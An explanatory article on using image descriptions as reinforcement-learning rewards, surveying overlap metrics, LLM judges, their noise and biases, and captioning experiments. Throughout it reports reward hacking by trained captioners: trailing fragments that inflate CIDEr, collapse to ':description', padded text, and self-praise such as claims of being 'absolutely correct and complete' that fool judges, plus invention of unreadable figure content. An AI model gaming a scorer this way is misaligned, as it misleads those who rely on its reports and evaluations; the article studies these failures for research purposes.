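# Image descriptions as reward signals in reinforcement learning: noise, reward hacking and checkable alternatives

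## How does a written image description become a reward?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When the output is an image description, the developer has to score free-form text, and every known method of doing so has flaws. These flaws matter because training pushes the model toward whatever scores well, whether or not its perception of the image improves. Most experiments on this problem date from 2025 and 2026 and use open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, which are small compared with the strongest systems.

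### From picture to text, and from reward to update

A typical vision-language model has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of numerical vectors, a small network called a projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) built models this way from a pretrained encoder, a pretrained language model and a projector with random starting values. They trained these models first on image-caption pairs and then on instructions.

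The most direct way to teach description is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce existing captions word for word. But an image has many good captions, and the training data usually include only one. Xing and colleagues argue that a model trained to match that caption tends to memorise it. In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) warn that the student model may pick up its teacher's narrative style without understanding images any better. In their tests, a 7-billion-parameter model's captions won fewer comparisons after it was fine-tuned on captions refined from human experts' descriptions.

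Reinforcement learning drops the copying. The model in training, called the policy, writes its own captions, and the reward alone separates the better ones from the worse. Recent captioning work relies largely on one algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO gets its estimate more cheaply. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and takes their average reward as the baseline. Each output *i* then receives an advantage:

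A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of output *i*, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group.

Suppose the policy writes four captions for one photograph, and they earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7, so the deviations are +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. Dividing these by their standard deviation, about 0.141, gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training raises the probability of every token in the first caption and lowers the probability of every token in the last. The two middle captions contribute nothing, however good they are, because their rewards equal the mean.

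Two further terms keep the update small. The first uses ρ, the ratio of a token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that wrote the caption. For each token, GRPO maximises the smaller of ρ·A and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A, so once a token in a good caption has become more likely by a factor of 1+ε, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model from before reinforcement learning.

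The advantage formula counts only differences within the group. If a scorer is too generous by 0.1 to all four captions, the advantages stay the same. If the rewards are 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68, the advantages are again +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, although the gaps between the rewards are a tenth as large as before. When the rewards in a group barely vary, the standard deviation is small and the advantages are correspondingly large, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the algorithm's biases. The signal vanishes only when all the rewards are identical. Group size also matters, since a mean over a few scores is a rough baseline. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, while Huang and colleagues sampled four captions per image.

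### Two reasons to want a description

Some projects train captioners to produce training data for other vision-language models and for text-to-image models. Good captions are expensive, and Huang and colleagues put commercial human annotation at roughly $5 to $10 per image for one widely used dataset. A small model that describes images well can replace much of that labour. Huang's group used captioners with 3 and 7 billion parameters to rewrite the captions of about 3.5 million images, then trained new vision-language models on the results. These models averaged between 43.0 and 43.2 over nine benchmarks, while an otherwise identical model trained on captions from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, averaged 41.8. The gain is modest, but the 3-billion-parameter captioner was enough to get it. Xing and colleagues used a captioner of the same size to label five million images for the same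 purpose.

In other projects, the model writes a description as a step towards an answer. For example, the policy receives a geometry problem with a diagram and writes down what the diagram shows before it starts to calculate. Ordinary reinforcement learning checks only the final answer, so a model can misread the diagram, reach the right number by luck, and have the misreading reinforced. A written description makes it possible to inspect how the model read the diagram. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, call this approach "describe-then-reason" and say it aims to evaluate visual understanding directly through an explicit reward.

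The two uses require somewhat different texts. A caption meant as training data should cover the image broadly, because nobody knows in advance which details will be useful for training a later model. A description that precedes reasoning can leave out the background and the page colour, as long as it gives the angle at vertex B correctly. In both cases, the developer has to convert the text into a numerical reward.

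### Word overlap, the oldest score

There are four main ways to turn an image description into a reward: measure its overlap with a reference text, score it with a trained reward model, ask an LLM judge to grade it, or apply a fixed rule to a checkable answer connected with it.

The first methods scored a machine's caption by how much of its wording it shared with reference captions written by people. *DeepDiary* (2016), a study of captioning for photographs from wearable cameras, defines the usual metrics. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is the fraction of the caption's short word sequences that also appear in the references. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the caption and a reference. CIDEr compares the two texts' profiles of word sequences and gives rarer sequences more weight. *CIDEr* (2014) proposed it for image descriptions,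 as a measure of agreement with a consensus of human captions.

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used these metrics as rewards. Their method samples a caption, subtracts from its score the score of the caption that the model would produce at test time, and reinforces the sample if the difference is positive. The test-time caption's score serves as the baseline, as the group average does in GRPO. With CIDEr as the reward, they raised the best CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with several human captions each.

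The choice of metric made a large difference, however. When they trained a model on METEOR, another overlap metric, its METEOR score rose from 24.1 to 25.9, but its CIDEr score fell from 90.9 to 80.5. Its BLEU and ROUGE-L scores fell too. If all these metrics measured caption quality, improving one score should not have lowered the others so much.

There was already reason to doubt that higher scores on automatic metrics meant better captions. In a 2015 captioning contest on COCO, some models outscored the human captions on BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr, but human judges found none of the models superior, according to the review *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022). *SPICE* (2016), which introduced a rival metric, reports that the human captions ranked seventh by CIDEr and fourth by METEOR. Across the contest's entries, CIDEr correlated with human judgments of quality at only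 0.43, and BLEU and ROUGE-L appeared to give lower scores to more detailed captions.

Penalizing detail is a minor flaw in a metric for one-sentence captions, but it makes the metric unsuitable when the goal is a detailed description. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) calls overlap metrics poorly matched to long captions because valid ones differ in wording, order, length and level of detail. A caption that starts with the chairs and ends with the awning can be as good as one in the reverse order, but ROUGE-L will score it lower if the reference uses the reverse order. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *CCCaption* that human captions are often incomplete and sometimes wrong, so a model may lose credit for a true statement that the annotator left out.

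Huang and colleagues tried the old recipe on modern models, with ROUGE-L as the reward in GRPO. On one dataset a 2-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-L score went up from 27.0 to 28.1, yet its captions beat those of the untrained model in only 40.8% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. On the same dataset a 7-billion-parameter model did improve, winning 58.4%. Overlap evidently carries some information about quality, though one would not want to depend on it. (GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, decided these comparisons, so the percentages inherit whatever biases it has.)

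### Reward hacking

When Rennie and colleagues trained with CIDEr, most of the gains in the score came from incomplete fragments such as "with a" and "and a", a problem that has persisted in captioning since. Those words are very common in human captions, so they add overlap at little risk, and the safeguards against gaming in the version of CIDEr they used did not prevent this. The team's fix was to count the end-of-sentence marker as a word, which sharply cut the reward for captions that broke off mid-phrase.

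This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting its flaws, without improving at the intended task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective, r\*, which captures what developers want but which nobody can compute, from the proxy, r̃, which developers can compute and therefore optimise. The two tend to rise together early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy toward unusual outputs for which the proxy is a poor guide, and r̃ keeps rising while r\* stalls or falls. The survey also cites a stricter definition that requires true performance to get worse. A caption that earned more reward but stayed as bad as before would not count under that definition, though the training would still have failed.

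The policy came to end its captions with "with a" because, among the captions it sampled, the ones with that ending scored higher on CIDEr, and the update made them more common. This happened without any intention or understanding of CIDEr on the policy's part.

### Reward models, judges and rules

Word overlap doesn't measure meaning, so the obvious remedy is a scorer that does. One option is a reward model, a network trained to output a quality score. It usually trains on pairs of outputs in which a person preferred one to the other, and it learns to give the preferred output the higher score. Another option is an LLM judge, an existing language or vision-language model that needs only a grading prompt, not this training. In one baseline that Huang and colleagues compare with their own method, the judge is prompted to grade accuracy, completeness and writing quality with a single number,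 where 0 to 3 means major inaccuracies or missing key information and 9 to 10 means excellent. In its judge baselines, *ClaimDiff-RL* rescales a grade of this kind from 0–10 to 0–1 and passes it to GRPO, with eight captions per image.

Both scorers can recognise a paraphrase, and neither strictly needs a reference caption, but the scorer's biases become part of the reward. According to Wang and colleagues, a reward model compresses varied human preferences into one number, and training then finds the features that happened to please the annotators, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. An AI judge has its own blind spots and preferences in wording. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that overall scores for video descriptions do not reliably ensure factual accuracy and invite hacking through style, while comparison with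 a reference is too rigid.

The remaining option is a verifiable reward, which a fixed rule computes. This has worked very well in mathematics and programming, where a rule can compare the final number with the known answer or run the code against tests. The reward doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, so a policy can't exploit them. But the rule is narrow, and a policy that guesses the right number receives the same reward as one that derives it.

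Why not apply a rule to descriptions directly? An exact match with a reference caption would reject practically every good caption ever written, since two people describing the same street will hardly produce the same paragraph. Matching facts instead of words sounds more promising, and Tang and colleagues show what it would take. Let B_x be the set of basic facts in the image and B_y the set of basic facts stated in the caption. Then:

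completeness = |B_x ∩ B_y| / |B_x|

correctness = |B_x ∩ B_y| / |B_y|

In their example, a caption of a drink is less complete if it leaves out the ice cubes, and less correct if it turns the container into a plastic cup with a handle. The definitions are clear, but they rely on sets of facts that nobody has, since any list of the facts in an image could be extended (the reflection in the glass, the grain of the table). Which facts a caption should mention depends on who will read it and why. Huang and colleagues therefore describe caption quality as open-ended, subjective and dependent on context, with no deterministic checker.

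A rule can still check a short answer about an image, even if it can't check a whole description. For "What color is the frisbee?", a program can compare the model's answer with the reference answer, "red". Xing and colleagues have a language model answer questions about the image using only the caption, and they reward the caption when the answers are right. Zhang and colleagues skip the caption and ask the policy itself short visual questions.

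## Why does the score of a long description say so little about what the model saw?

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced PEARL, avoid captions because they distrust any score a caption could receive. They argue that the score of a long, unstructured text depends heavily on phrasing and redundancy, so it only loosely tracks the visual understanding that a reasoning problem requires, and a policy can learn to raise it without perceiving images any better. The argument is plausible, but their paper does not isolate this effect in an experiment, which would involve rewording a description without changing its facts and having the judge score it again. The paper does show that GRPO on final answers leaves perception errors almost as frequent as before, but that result concerns rewarding answers, not descriptions. Support for the claim about descriptions has to come mostly from studies of judges.

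### Quality, bias and noise

A judge's score for a caption has three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A caption's score combines true quality, which is whatever the developer wants to measure, with noise and bias. Noise changes at random each time the same judge grades the same caption. Bias is a consistent effect unrelated to quality, such as extra points for tidy headings. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split in experiments that add known biases to a judge.

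Even a caption's true quality can mislead, because it reduces many claims to one number. Suppose two captions of a geometry diagram each make 20 claims, and quality is the share that are correct. A caption that gets only the angle at vertex B wrong scores 0.95, while one that gets the angle right but the page colour and typeface wrong scores 0.90. A judge that made no mistakes would score the first caption higher, although only the second helps solve the problem.

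An overall score also has to weigh accuracy against coverage and readability, and there is no agreed weighting. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) compared the 3-billion-parameter captioner from Xing and colleagues with an ordinary model of the same size. The trained captioner's descriptions were three times as long, and a language model that saw only the descriptions answered more questions about the images, scoring 82.6 instead of 70.0. But the trained captioner did worse on wins and losses decided by an LLM judge, scoring −50.6 against −34.0, so the two measures disagree about which model writes better captions.

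Even a correct claim may not come from the image. A model trained on text about thousands of kitchens can mention a sink without detecting one in the picture. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) had models describe 250 scientific figures. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 out of 100 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.2. The researchers then blurred labels that could not be inferred from the rest of the figure. Despite the similar description scores, GPT-5.2 invented the unreadable content in 96% of cases, while Gemini expressed uncertainty in 71%.

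Surface features of the text can bias the score, and length is the best-known example. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reviews earlier findings that judges of multimodal output, like judges of plain text, favour wordy answers. According to the same paper, longer captions also contain more hallucinations, because the model relies more on its own text and less on the image as it writes. A judge that favours length therefore rewards the captions most likely to contain hallucinations. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *CaptionQA* that judge-based benchmarks confuse usefulness with verbosity.

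Repetition can have the same effect, since a caption that mentions the red awning twice looks more detailed without stating another fact. A confident tone is also a risk. *VCap* (2026) instructs its judge to penalise repetition and claims of completeness such as "all elements have been described", presumably because such claims appear in captions and a judge might otherwise accept them as true.

The judge can also misread the image. It is usually a vision-language model with the same kinds of weakness as the policy. If both mistake a 6 for an 8, the judge rewards the error and marks down any caption that gives the correct digit.

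### What averaging repairs

If two captions of 20 claims each differ by one error, their true qualities are 0.05 apart. If the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.141. The better caption then leads by 0.05 / 0.141 = 0.35 standard deviations on average. If the noise is normally distributed, the better caption gets the higher score about 64% of the time, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

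If the judge scores each caption 16 times, independently, averaging divides the noise by √16 = 4, and the better caption wins about 92% of the time. Now give the worse caption a bonus of 0.1 because the judge likes its style. Its expected score is 0.05 higher than its rival's, and averaging works against the better caption:

| Chance that the better caption wins | One score each | Average of 16 scores |
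|---|---|---|
| No bias | 64% | 92% |
| Worse caption gets a bonus of 0.1 | 36% | 8% |

Scoring each caption 16 times measures the wrong quantity more precisely. It also takes many calls to the judge, since eight captions per image would require 128 calls for a single image.

Noise in the scores mostly slows learning, since each update combines many images and the random errors largely cancel over thousands of updates. GRPO makes the problem somewhat worse because it gives a group of captions advantages of ordinary size even when they are equally good and their scores differ only by noise.

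Bias pushes in the same direction at every update, so it doesn't cancel out. If a policy uses the favoured style in only some of its captions, style will decide the ranking in many groups, and training will make that style more common. If the bonus is for a single feature, such as a closing sentence of self-praise, the pressure stops only once every caption has it. If the bonus is for length, the pressure continues, because some captions in a group will always be longer than others.

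### How steady are the judges?

The assumed noise of 0.1 is realistic. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) had 26 models grade responses to mostly visual tasks from 1 to 10, and measured how much the grades varied between runs. The variance was 0.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 0.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. On a scale from 0 to 1, these variances correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.05, 0.09 and 0.14.

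Judges are also inconsistent when they score plain text. On a benchmark of chat answers, the most consistent judge in *Rating Roulette* (2025) gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response and found that at least one in five differed from the most frequent score. Ties were also very common, and GRPO gives tied captions the same advantage.

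Scores also vary with the wording of the judge's instructions. *TASTE* (2026) tested how well small open vision-language models could choose the better of two graphic designs. Their accuracy averaged only 51 to 54%, with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 percentage points across eight paraphrases of the question. The order of the two designs alone determined between 44% and 87% of the verdicts. The test used designs rather than captions, and order matters only when a judge compares outputs side by side, but the sensitivity to paraphrase is a reason to worry about scores given to one caption at a time as well. A developer normally uses one grading prompt throughout training, so whatever its wording happens to favour becomes a bias in the reward.

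A judge's consistency is weak evidence that its grades are accurate, since a judge that gave every caption a 7 would have no noise. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore reports the self-consistency of its text judges separately from their agreement with people. Lee and colleagues tested more directly whether judges use the image by replacing it with a black rectangle, which should make the grade fall sharply. On average, grades fell by only 5% of the possible drop for GPT-4.1 mini, 8% for the large open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and 19% for GPT-5.1. When the image was replaced with an unrelated photograph instead, they fell by 16%, 21% and 30%.

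If a judge's grade barely changes when the image is removed, the judge is grading the text. Not every judge does this. Gemini 3 Pro's grades fell by 91% when a black image replaced the original and by 96% when the wrong photograph did. But a training run needs a great many grades, which makes small, cheap judges attractive, and several of those did badly on this test.

### Do judges agree with people?

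People also struggle to give overall scores. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) first asked annotators to rate detailed descriptions from 1 to 5, but dropped this method because the annotators agreed too little. Most captions covered the main content, and it was hard to decide between a 3 and a 4. The team then asked which of two captions was better, and collected more than 6,000 such votes on captions by human writers and 14 models.

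They then compared the votes with automatic verdicts of better, worse or tie. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the human verdict in 62.8% of pairs. Two human annotators matched each other in 68.3%, while a rule that simply prefers the longer caption managed 58.5%. GPT-4o was thus a little less than halfway between a rule that ignores the image and a second person. All three did worse on captions from closely matched models:

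| Agreement with human verdicts | Most unequal models | Most similar models |
|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 74.0% | 55.7% |
| Longer caption wins | 67.2% | 52.1% |

The right-hand column is more relevant to reinforcement learning. GRPO compares captions that one policy generated for one image, and these will often be closer in quality than captions from two different models.

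Despite these figures, Cheng and colleagues are optimistic about using judges to rank models, and with good reason. When they ranked whole models by GPT-4o's verdicts, the ranking correlated at 0.93 with the human one. GPT-4o's estimate of a model's win rate was off by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.2 for the overlap metric METEOR. They conclude that GPT-4o's disagreements with people are mostly random, and random errors average out in a leaderboard. But a reward has to meet a higher standard. A judge can rank 14 existing models fairly and still have a weakness that none of them exploits, and training selects for outputs that exploit such weaknesses.

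Scores for single captions show a similar gap. Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, had experienced annotators rate 500 captions. An overall score from GPT-4 correlated with their ratings at 0.40, hardly better than METEOR at 0.36. The team's own metric, DCScore, splits a caption into its smallest self-contained statements and checks each one, and it reached 0.66. This suggests that the single grade loses a good deal of information, although DCScore also relied on experts to break up the reference captions, so the comparison changes more than one thing. (Claim-level judges make mistakes of their own, as an audit in *ClaimDiff-RL* found.)

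A low correlation can come from either noise or bias. If the true quality of captions varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, noise of 0.1 would by itself limit the correlation to about 0.45. Ratings on separate dimensions are more informative. *VELA* (Matsuda, Wada and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of captions averaging over 100 words for descriptiveness, relevance and fluency, where relevance means freedom from wrong objects, attributes and relations. It measured agreement using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. On one test set, GPT-4o, working without reference captions, reached 0.54 for descriptiveness, against 0.56 for people. For relevance it reached only 0.37, against 0.47, with a spread of ±0.06 rather than the ±0.01 for the other dimensions. On a second test set the gap in relevance was wider, at 0.37 against 0.53. GPT-4o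 judged how much a caption covered about as well as people did, but was much worse than they were at judging whether the caption was right.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from short captions. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on Polaris, a collection of captions with ratings averaged over several people. Scores from LLaVA-Critic, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for judging, correlated with these ratings at 0.906. A larger judge is not necessarily better, since the correlation for Phi-4, with 15 billion parameters, was only 0.128. But Polaris captions average 9.4 words, according to Matsuda and colleagues. A caption that short makes perhaps two or three claims, so a single score has little to summarize.

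On a benchmark of 14 more varied visual tasks, the judges that Kumar and colleagues tested matched the human score exactly, on a five-point scale, only 32 to 34% of the time. They scored answers that people rated 1 too high by 0.9 to 2.0 points, and answers rated 5 too low by 0.7 to 1.0. Some of this compression toward the middle is probably an artefact, because each human score came from a single person and some of the 1s will have been mistakes. GRPO would undo an even compression when it divides by the standard deviation. But compression shrinks the real differences between captions' scores, while the noise may stay as large as before.

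A panel of different judges could cancel out biases that its members don't share. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images and then score one another's captions, producing 1.29 million scores. After adjusting for each model's caption quality and its leniency as a judge, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. Some related models also favoured one another, which is a risk when the policy and the judge come from the same family. Combining several judges reduced the bias.

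A panel of judges can't remove a bias that all its members share. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) reports such a case for generated images. Three judges agreed with one another in 74% of comparisons, while human annotators did so in only 54%. But the judges' majority agreed with the human majority at a level of only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People called 30 of the 60 pairs about the same, while the judges did so for only five. Anyone who took agreement among the judges as a sign of accuracy would have trusted them more than the people.

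### Which errors do harm?

Agreement figures count every error alike, but training does not respond to every error alike. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this for policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. Their theory covers a simplified policy with one prompt, a finite set of possible outputs and exact gradients. In the simplest version, training changes an output's logit (the number that sets its probability) at the rate

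π(y) · A(y)

where π(y) is the current probability of output *y*, and A(y) is its reward minus the average reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

Two kinds of error are mostly harmless. If a bad output gets a score below the average, training makes that output less likely, and it matters little whether the judge gave it 0.1 or 0.3. If the policy almost never produces an output, π(y) is close to zero and a wrong score for it has almost no effect. For example, a judge that overrates Latin captions would do no damage to a policy that writes only English.

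A reward error is familiar as a source of harm when a bad output gets a higher reward than the best one, so that training moves toward the bad output. Shang and colleagues add a less obvious case, in which a bad output gets a middling reward but the policy produces it far more often than the best output. In their simulations, the best output earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy produces the best output 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, the average reward is −0.44, and the two outputs have advantages of 1.44 and 1.24. Multiplying each advantage by the output's probability gives rates of about 0.014 and 0.37. The mediocre output therefore gains roughly 26 times as fast despite its lower reward, and the policy concentrates on it. If the best output was rare enough at the start, the delay in learning it can be arbitrarily long.

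Some errors even help, for the same reason. A judge that wrongly gave the mediocre output a very low score would keep the policy from settling on it.

Shang and colleagues did not study captions, but the fluent, generic caption is a natural candidate for the mediocre output, since policies write it readily and judges tend to accept it. Biases toward length, repetition and confident tone also look dangerous because they raise the scores of texts that a policy already produces.

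Partial credit can also lead a policy to learn only the easy part of a task. The team trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other and each earned half the reward, the model sometimes learned only the easy one. Rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both reward schemes tended to work. An overall caption grade also gives partial credit, so a policy could plausibly learn to name the large objects but never learn to read small text in the image.

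The theory also limits what agreement with people can predict. Shang and colleagues trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for the truth, and checked whether more accurate reward models produced larger improvements. A measure of accuracy that penalizes errors on below-average outputs less usually predicted improvement better than the standard measure did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. GPT-4o's 62.8% agreement with people is therefore a poor guide to what a captioner would learn from its scores, and the only reliable way to find out is to train one.

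## What do models learn when they are trained on a judge's overall score?

Three teams have trained captioners on a judge's overall score, each as a baseline for its own method. Teams rarely tune a baseline as carefully as their own method, so better tuning might have made some of the failures less severe. Several of the judge-trained captioners did write better descriptions than the models they started from.

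### Two small judges with opposite biases

Xing and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, using GRPO under two judges. One was UnifiedReward-2.0, a reward model of the same size. The other was a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B as it was before this training. Given almost the same prompt, each judge gave the caption an overall score from 1 to 5 for how comprehensively it covered the image, how detailed its descriptions of objects were, and how accurate it was.

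With UnifiedReward as the judge, the captions grew shorter throughout training, until the model wrote only ":description". The team traces this to the reward model's training data, which included many captions from text-to-image datasets. These captions are usually short and name only the main objects. The prompt's request for comprehensive coverage evidently did not outweigh what the reward model had learned from these captions.

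GRPO helps explain why the captions kept shrinking past a sensible length. GRPO compares captions only within a group, so a judge biased toward short text favours the shortest of several 50-word captions just as it earlier favoured the shortest of several 200-word captions. Once every caption in a group is the same string, the reward gives the model no signal to return to longer descriptions.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the opposite bias as a judge. It favoured verbose captions, and the policy learned to write long passages that had little to do with the image. Xing's team reports this preference but does not explain it. The prompt may have contributed, since it asked for comprehensive and detailed text. A judge this small may also be unable to check twenty statements against a picture, in which case it would score captions mostly on how thorough they look.

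### Two captions of one chart

The paper's appendix shows what both captioners wrote about a bar chart from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. The chart gives the share of Republicans and Republican-leaning Americans who said in February 2020 that the phrase "fights for what I believe in" described Donald Trump very well or fairly well. It breaks the answers down by age, education and ideology.

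The captioner trained on UnifiedReward wrote a single paragraph. It gives the title and lists the kinds of groups in the chart, but reports only one row in full, the 51% and 36% for all respondents. It mentions the values 87, 92 and 85 without attaching them to any group. The paragraph still includes a claim that it captures the findings in detail.

The captioner trained on the Qwen judge wrote ten numbered sections. Some of the figures are right, such as the 94% among conservatives, but others are wrong. The caption contradicts itself on age, describing younger groups as having lower percentages than older ones but giving 76% and 82% for the younger groups and 51% and 68% for the older ones. The chart's total for ages 50 to 64 is 92%. The caption also concludes that belief in Trump's commitment rises with education, although the chart's totals fall from 89% among people with a high school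 education or less to 80% among those with postgraduate degrees.

About 300 words of self-praise follow, calling the caption factual, insightful and logically structured, and finally "an excellent example of how to approach and describe an image".

### How much did the captions suffer?

Xing and colleagues measured the damage by having a text-only language model answer benchmark questions from the captions alone. The table gives the average over eleven benchmarks and the results on three of them. CapRL is their own method, and its reward comes from questions like these.

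| Captioner (3 billion parameters) | Average | Charts (ChartQA) | Infographics (InfoVQA) | Mathematics (WeMath) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.9 | 65.6 | 40.2 | 54.4 |
| Trained on UnifiedReward | 38.4 | 54.9 | 33.6 | 58.2 |
| Trained on the Qwen judge | 42.5 | 71.4 | 49.3 | 54.3 |
| Trained with CapRL | 48.3 | 80.5 | 64.8 | 60.1 |

A captioner that wrote only ":description" could not have supported correct answers to more than half of the chart questions, so the UnifiedReward row must come from an earlier stage of training, when the model still wrote captions. The final state would have scored much lower. The model's losses were largest on charts and infographics, where an answer often depends on one number out of dozens. It beat the untrained model on four benchmarks, three of them mathematical. Perhaps the questions in these benchmarks contain most of the necessary information,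 so a brief caption does less harm than a long one with mistakes.

The Qwen-judged captioner beat the untrained model on ten of the eleven benchmarks, and about three quarters of its total gain came from charts and infographics. So although it padded its descriptions, it had also learned to copy more numbers from the image, and enough of them were correct to improve its benchmark results.

In the original paper, Xing's team calls rewards from such judges "fundamentally unreliable". In a 2026 extension of the work to video, Xing and colleagues say that they can be unreliable in practice. The milder wording fits the evidence better, including a new run in the extension. A 4-billion-parameter video captioner trained on scores from a Qwen3-VL judge averaged 44.7 on questions answered from its captions, compared with 41.2 before this training and 47.5 with the team's own method.

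These comparisons also favour CapRL, because the test has the same form as CapRL's reward. In the image experiments, even the answering model is nearly the same, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen language model that the team fine-tuned for the test. The test also penalises padding only slightly, so 300 words of self-praise do little to lower a caption's score if the right figure appears somewhere in it.

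### What a reference caption changed

Huang and colleagues also trained baseline captioners on a judge's overall score, but tested them differently. Their judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, saw only the generated caption in one version and also saw a reference caption in another. They trained captioners of three sizes on 50,000 images, using captions refined from human descriptions as the references. GPT-4.1 again compared each captioner with its untrained version, and a 50% win rate meant no change.

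| Captioner | Win rate, judge without reference | Win rate, judge with reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 57.2% | 9.0% |
| 3 billion | 64.0% | 7.8% |
| 7 billion | 66.2% | 67.2% |

Without a reference, the overall score improved the captions at every model size. The 3-billion-parameter captioner did better than CapRL's, which won 59.4% on the same test. On a second set of images, with captions from GPT-4V, the two won 53.2% and 45.4% respectively, while the 2-billion-parameter model did not improve. So the ranking of the two approaches reverses when the test changes from answering questions to pairwise judging. Neither test is neutral. GPT-4.1 may share some of the training judge's preferences, and Huang's captioners had trained on images from the same collections as the test images.

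When the judge had a reference, the two smaller captioners collapsed. On most test images they wrote almost nothing about the picture and mostly wrote about the quality of their own text, such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete". It is unclear why a reference would cause this. The prompt asked the judge to compare two texts, and a small judge may have mistaken the caption's claim to be correct for the result of that comparison.

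The 7-billion-parameter captioner improved when trained with the same judge and prompt, so the judge's weakness was not enough to cause a collapse. As the theory of Shang and colleagues implies, the policy also has to produce the exploiting text often enough for training to reinforce it. Perhaps the larger model seldom praised its own captions before training.

Huang's team also tested the captioners on nine general benchmarks, where the model sees the image and answers questions directly. The collapsed 3-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3, down from 77.6 before training, but the drop was very uneven. On questions about scanned documents, its score fell only from 92.6 to 85.4, so it could still read documents. On A-OKVQA, which offers four possible answers per question, its score fell from 85.1 to 18.4. That is worse than random guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to give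 a usable answer. Training seems to have changed what the model writes far more than its ability to interpret images.

A milder version of this appeared in the successful run. After training without a reference, the 3-billion-parameter captioner wrote better captions according to GPT-4.1, but its average score on the general benchmarks fell from 77.6 to 71.3. A higher win rate for captions is therefore not evidence of better perception.

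Self-praise also appears with other kinds of scoring and in text-only tasks. Huang's team reports that CapRL's captions often end with a claim that the description should give "a pure text model" enough information to answer any question. The Qwen-judged caption of the Pew chart contains the same phrase, so the phrase may come from a shared captioning instruction. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that, in text-only tasks graded against lists of criteria, a judge could give high scores to responses that claimed to be correct. Scores fell when the researchers told the judge to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as satisfied.

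However, banning self-praise is not enough to make a good reward. In one of Huang's experiments, the judge graded every caption on four fixed criteria, one of which was that it contain no self-evaluation. The resulting captioner won 55.6% of comparisons with the untrained model, while the one trained on the plain overall score won 64.0%. The other three criteria were fluency, conciseness, and a combination of coherence and informativeness, so none of the four directly measured accuracy.

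### Does a stronger judge cure this?

The judges discussed so far had only 3 to 7 billion parameters, which might explain their failures. *ClaimDiff-RL* used a far stronger judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to train a captioner with 32 billion parameters. The captioner was first trained on long captions written by Gemini, then by reinforcement learning on Gemini's overall scores for captions of 10,000 images. As in Huang's experiments, the judge received a reference caption in only one of two versions.

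In these runs, the reward rose quickly while the captions became much shorter, especially without a reference. Gibberish and self-praise did not take over. Gemini then counted errors in captions for 160 images that also had human-written captions, and found that hallucinations fell rapidly while omissions rose. Gemini was also the judge used in training, so the measured drop in hallucinations partly reflects the same judgments the models were trained on.

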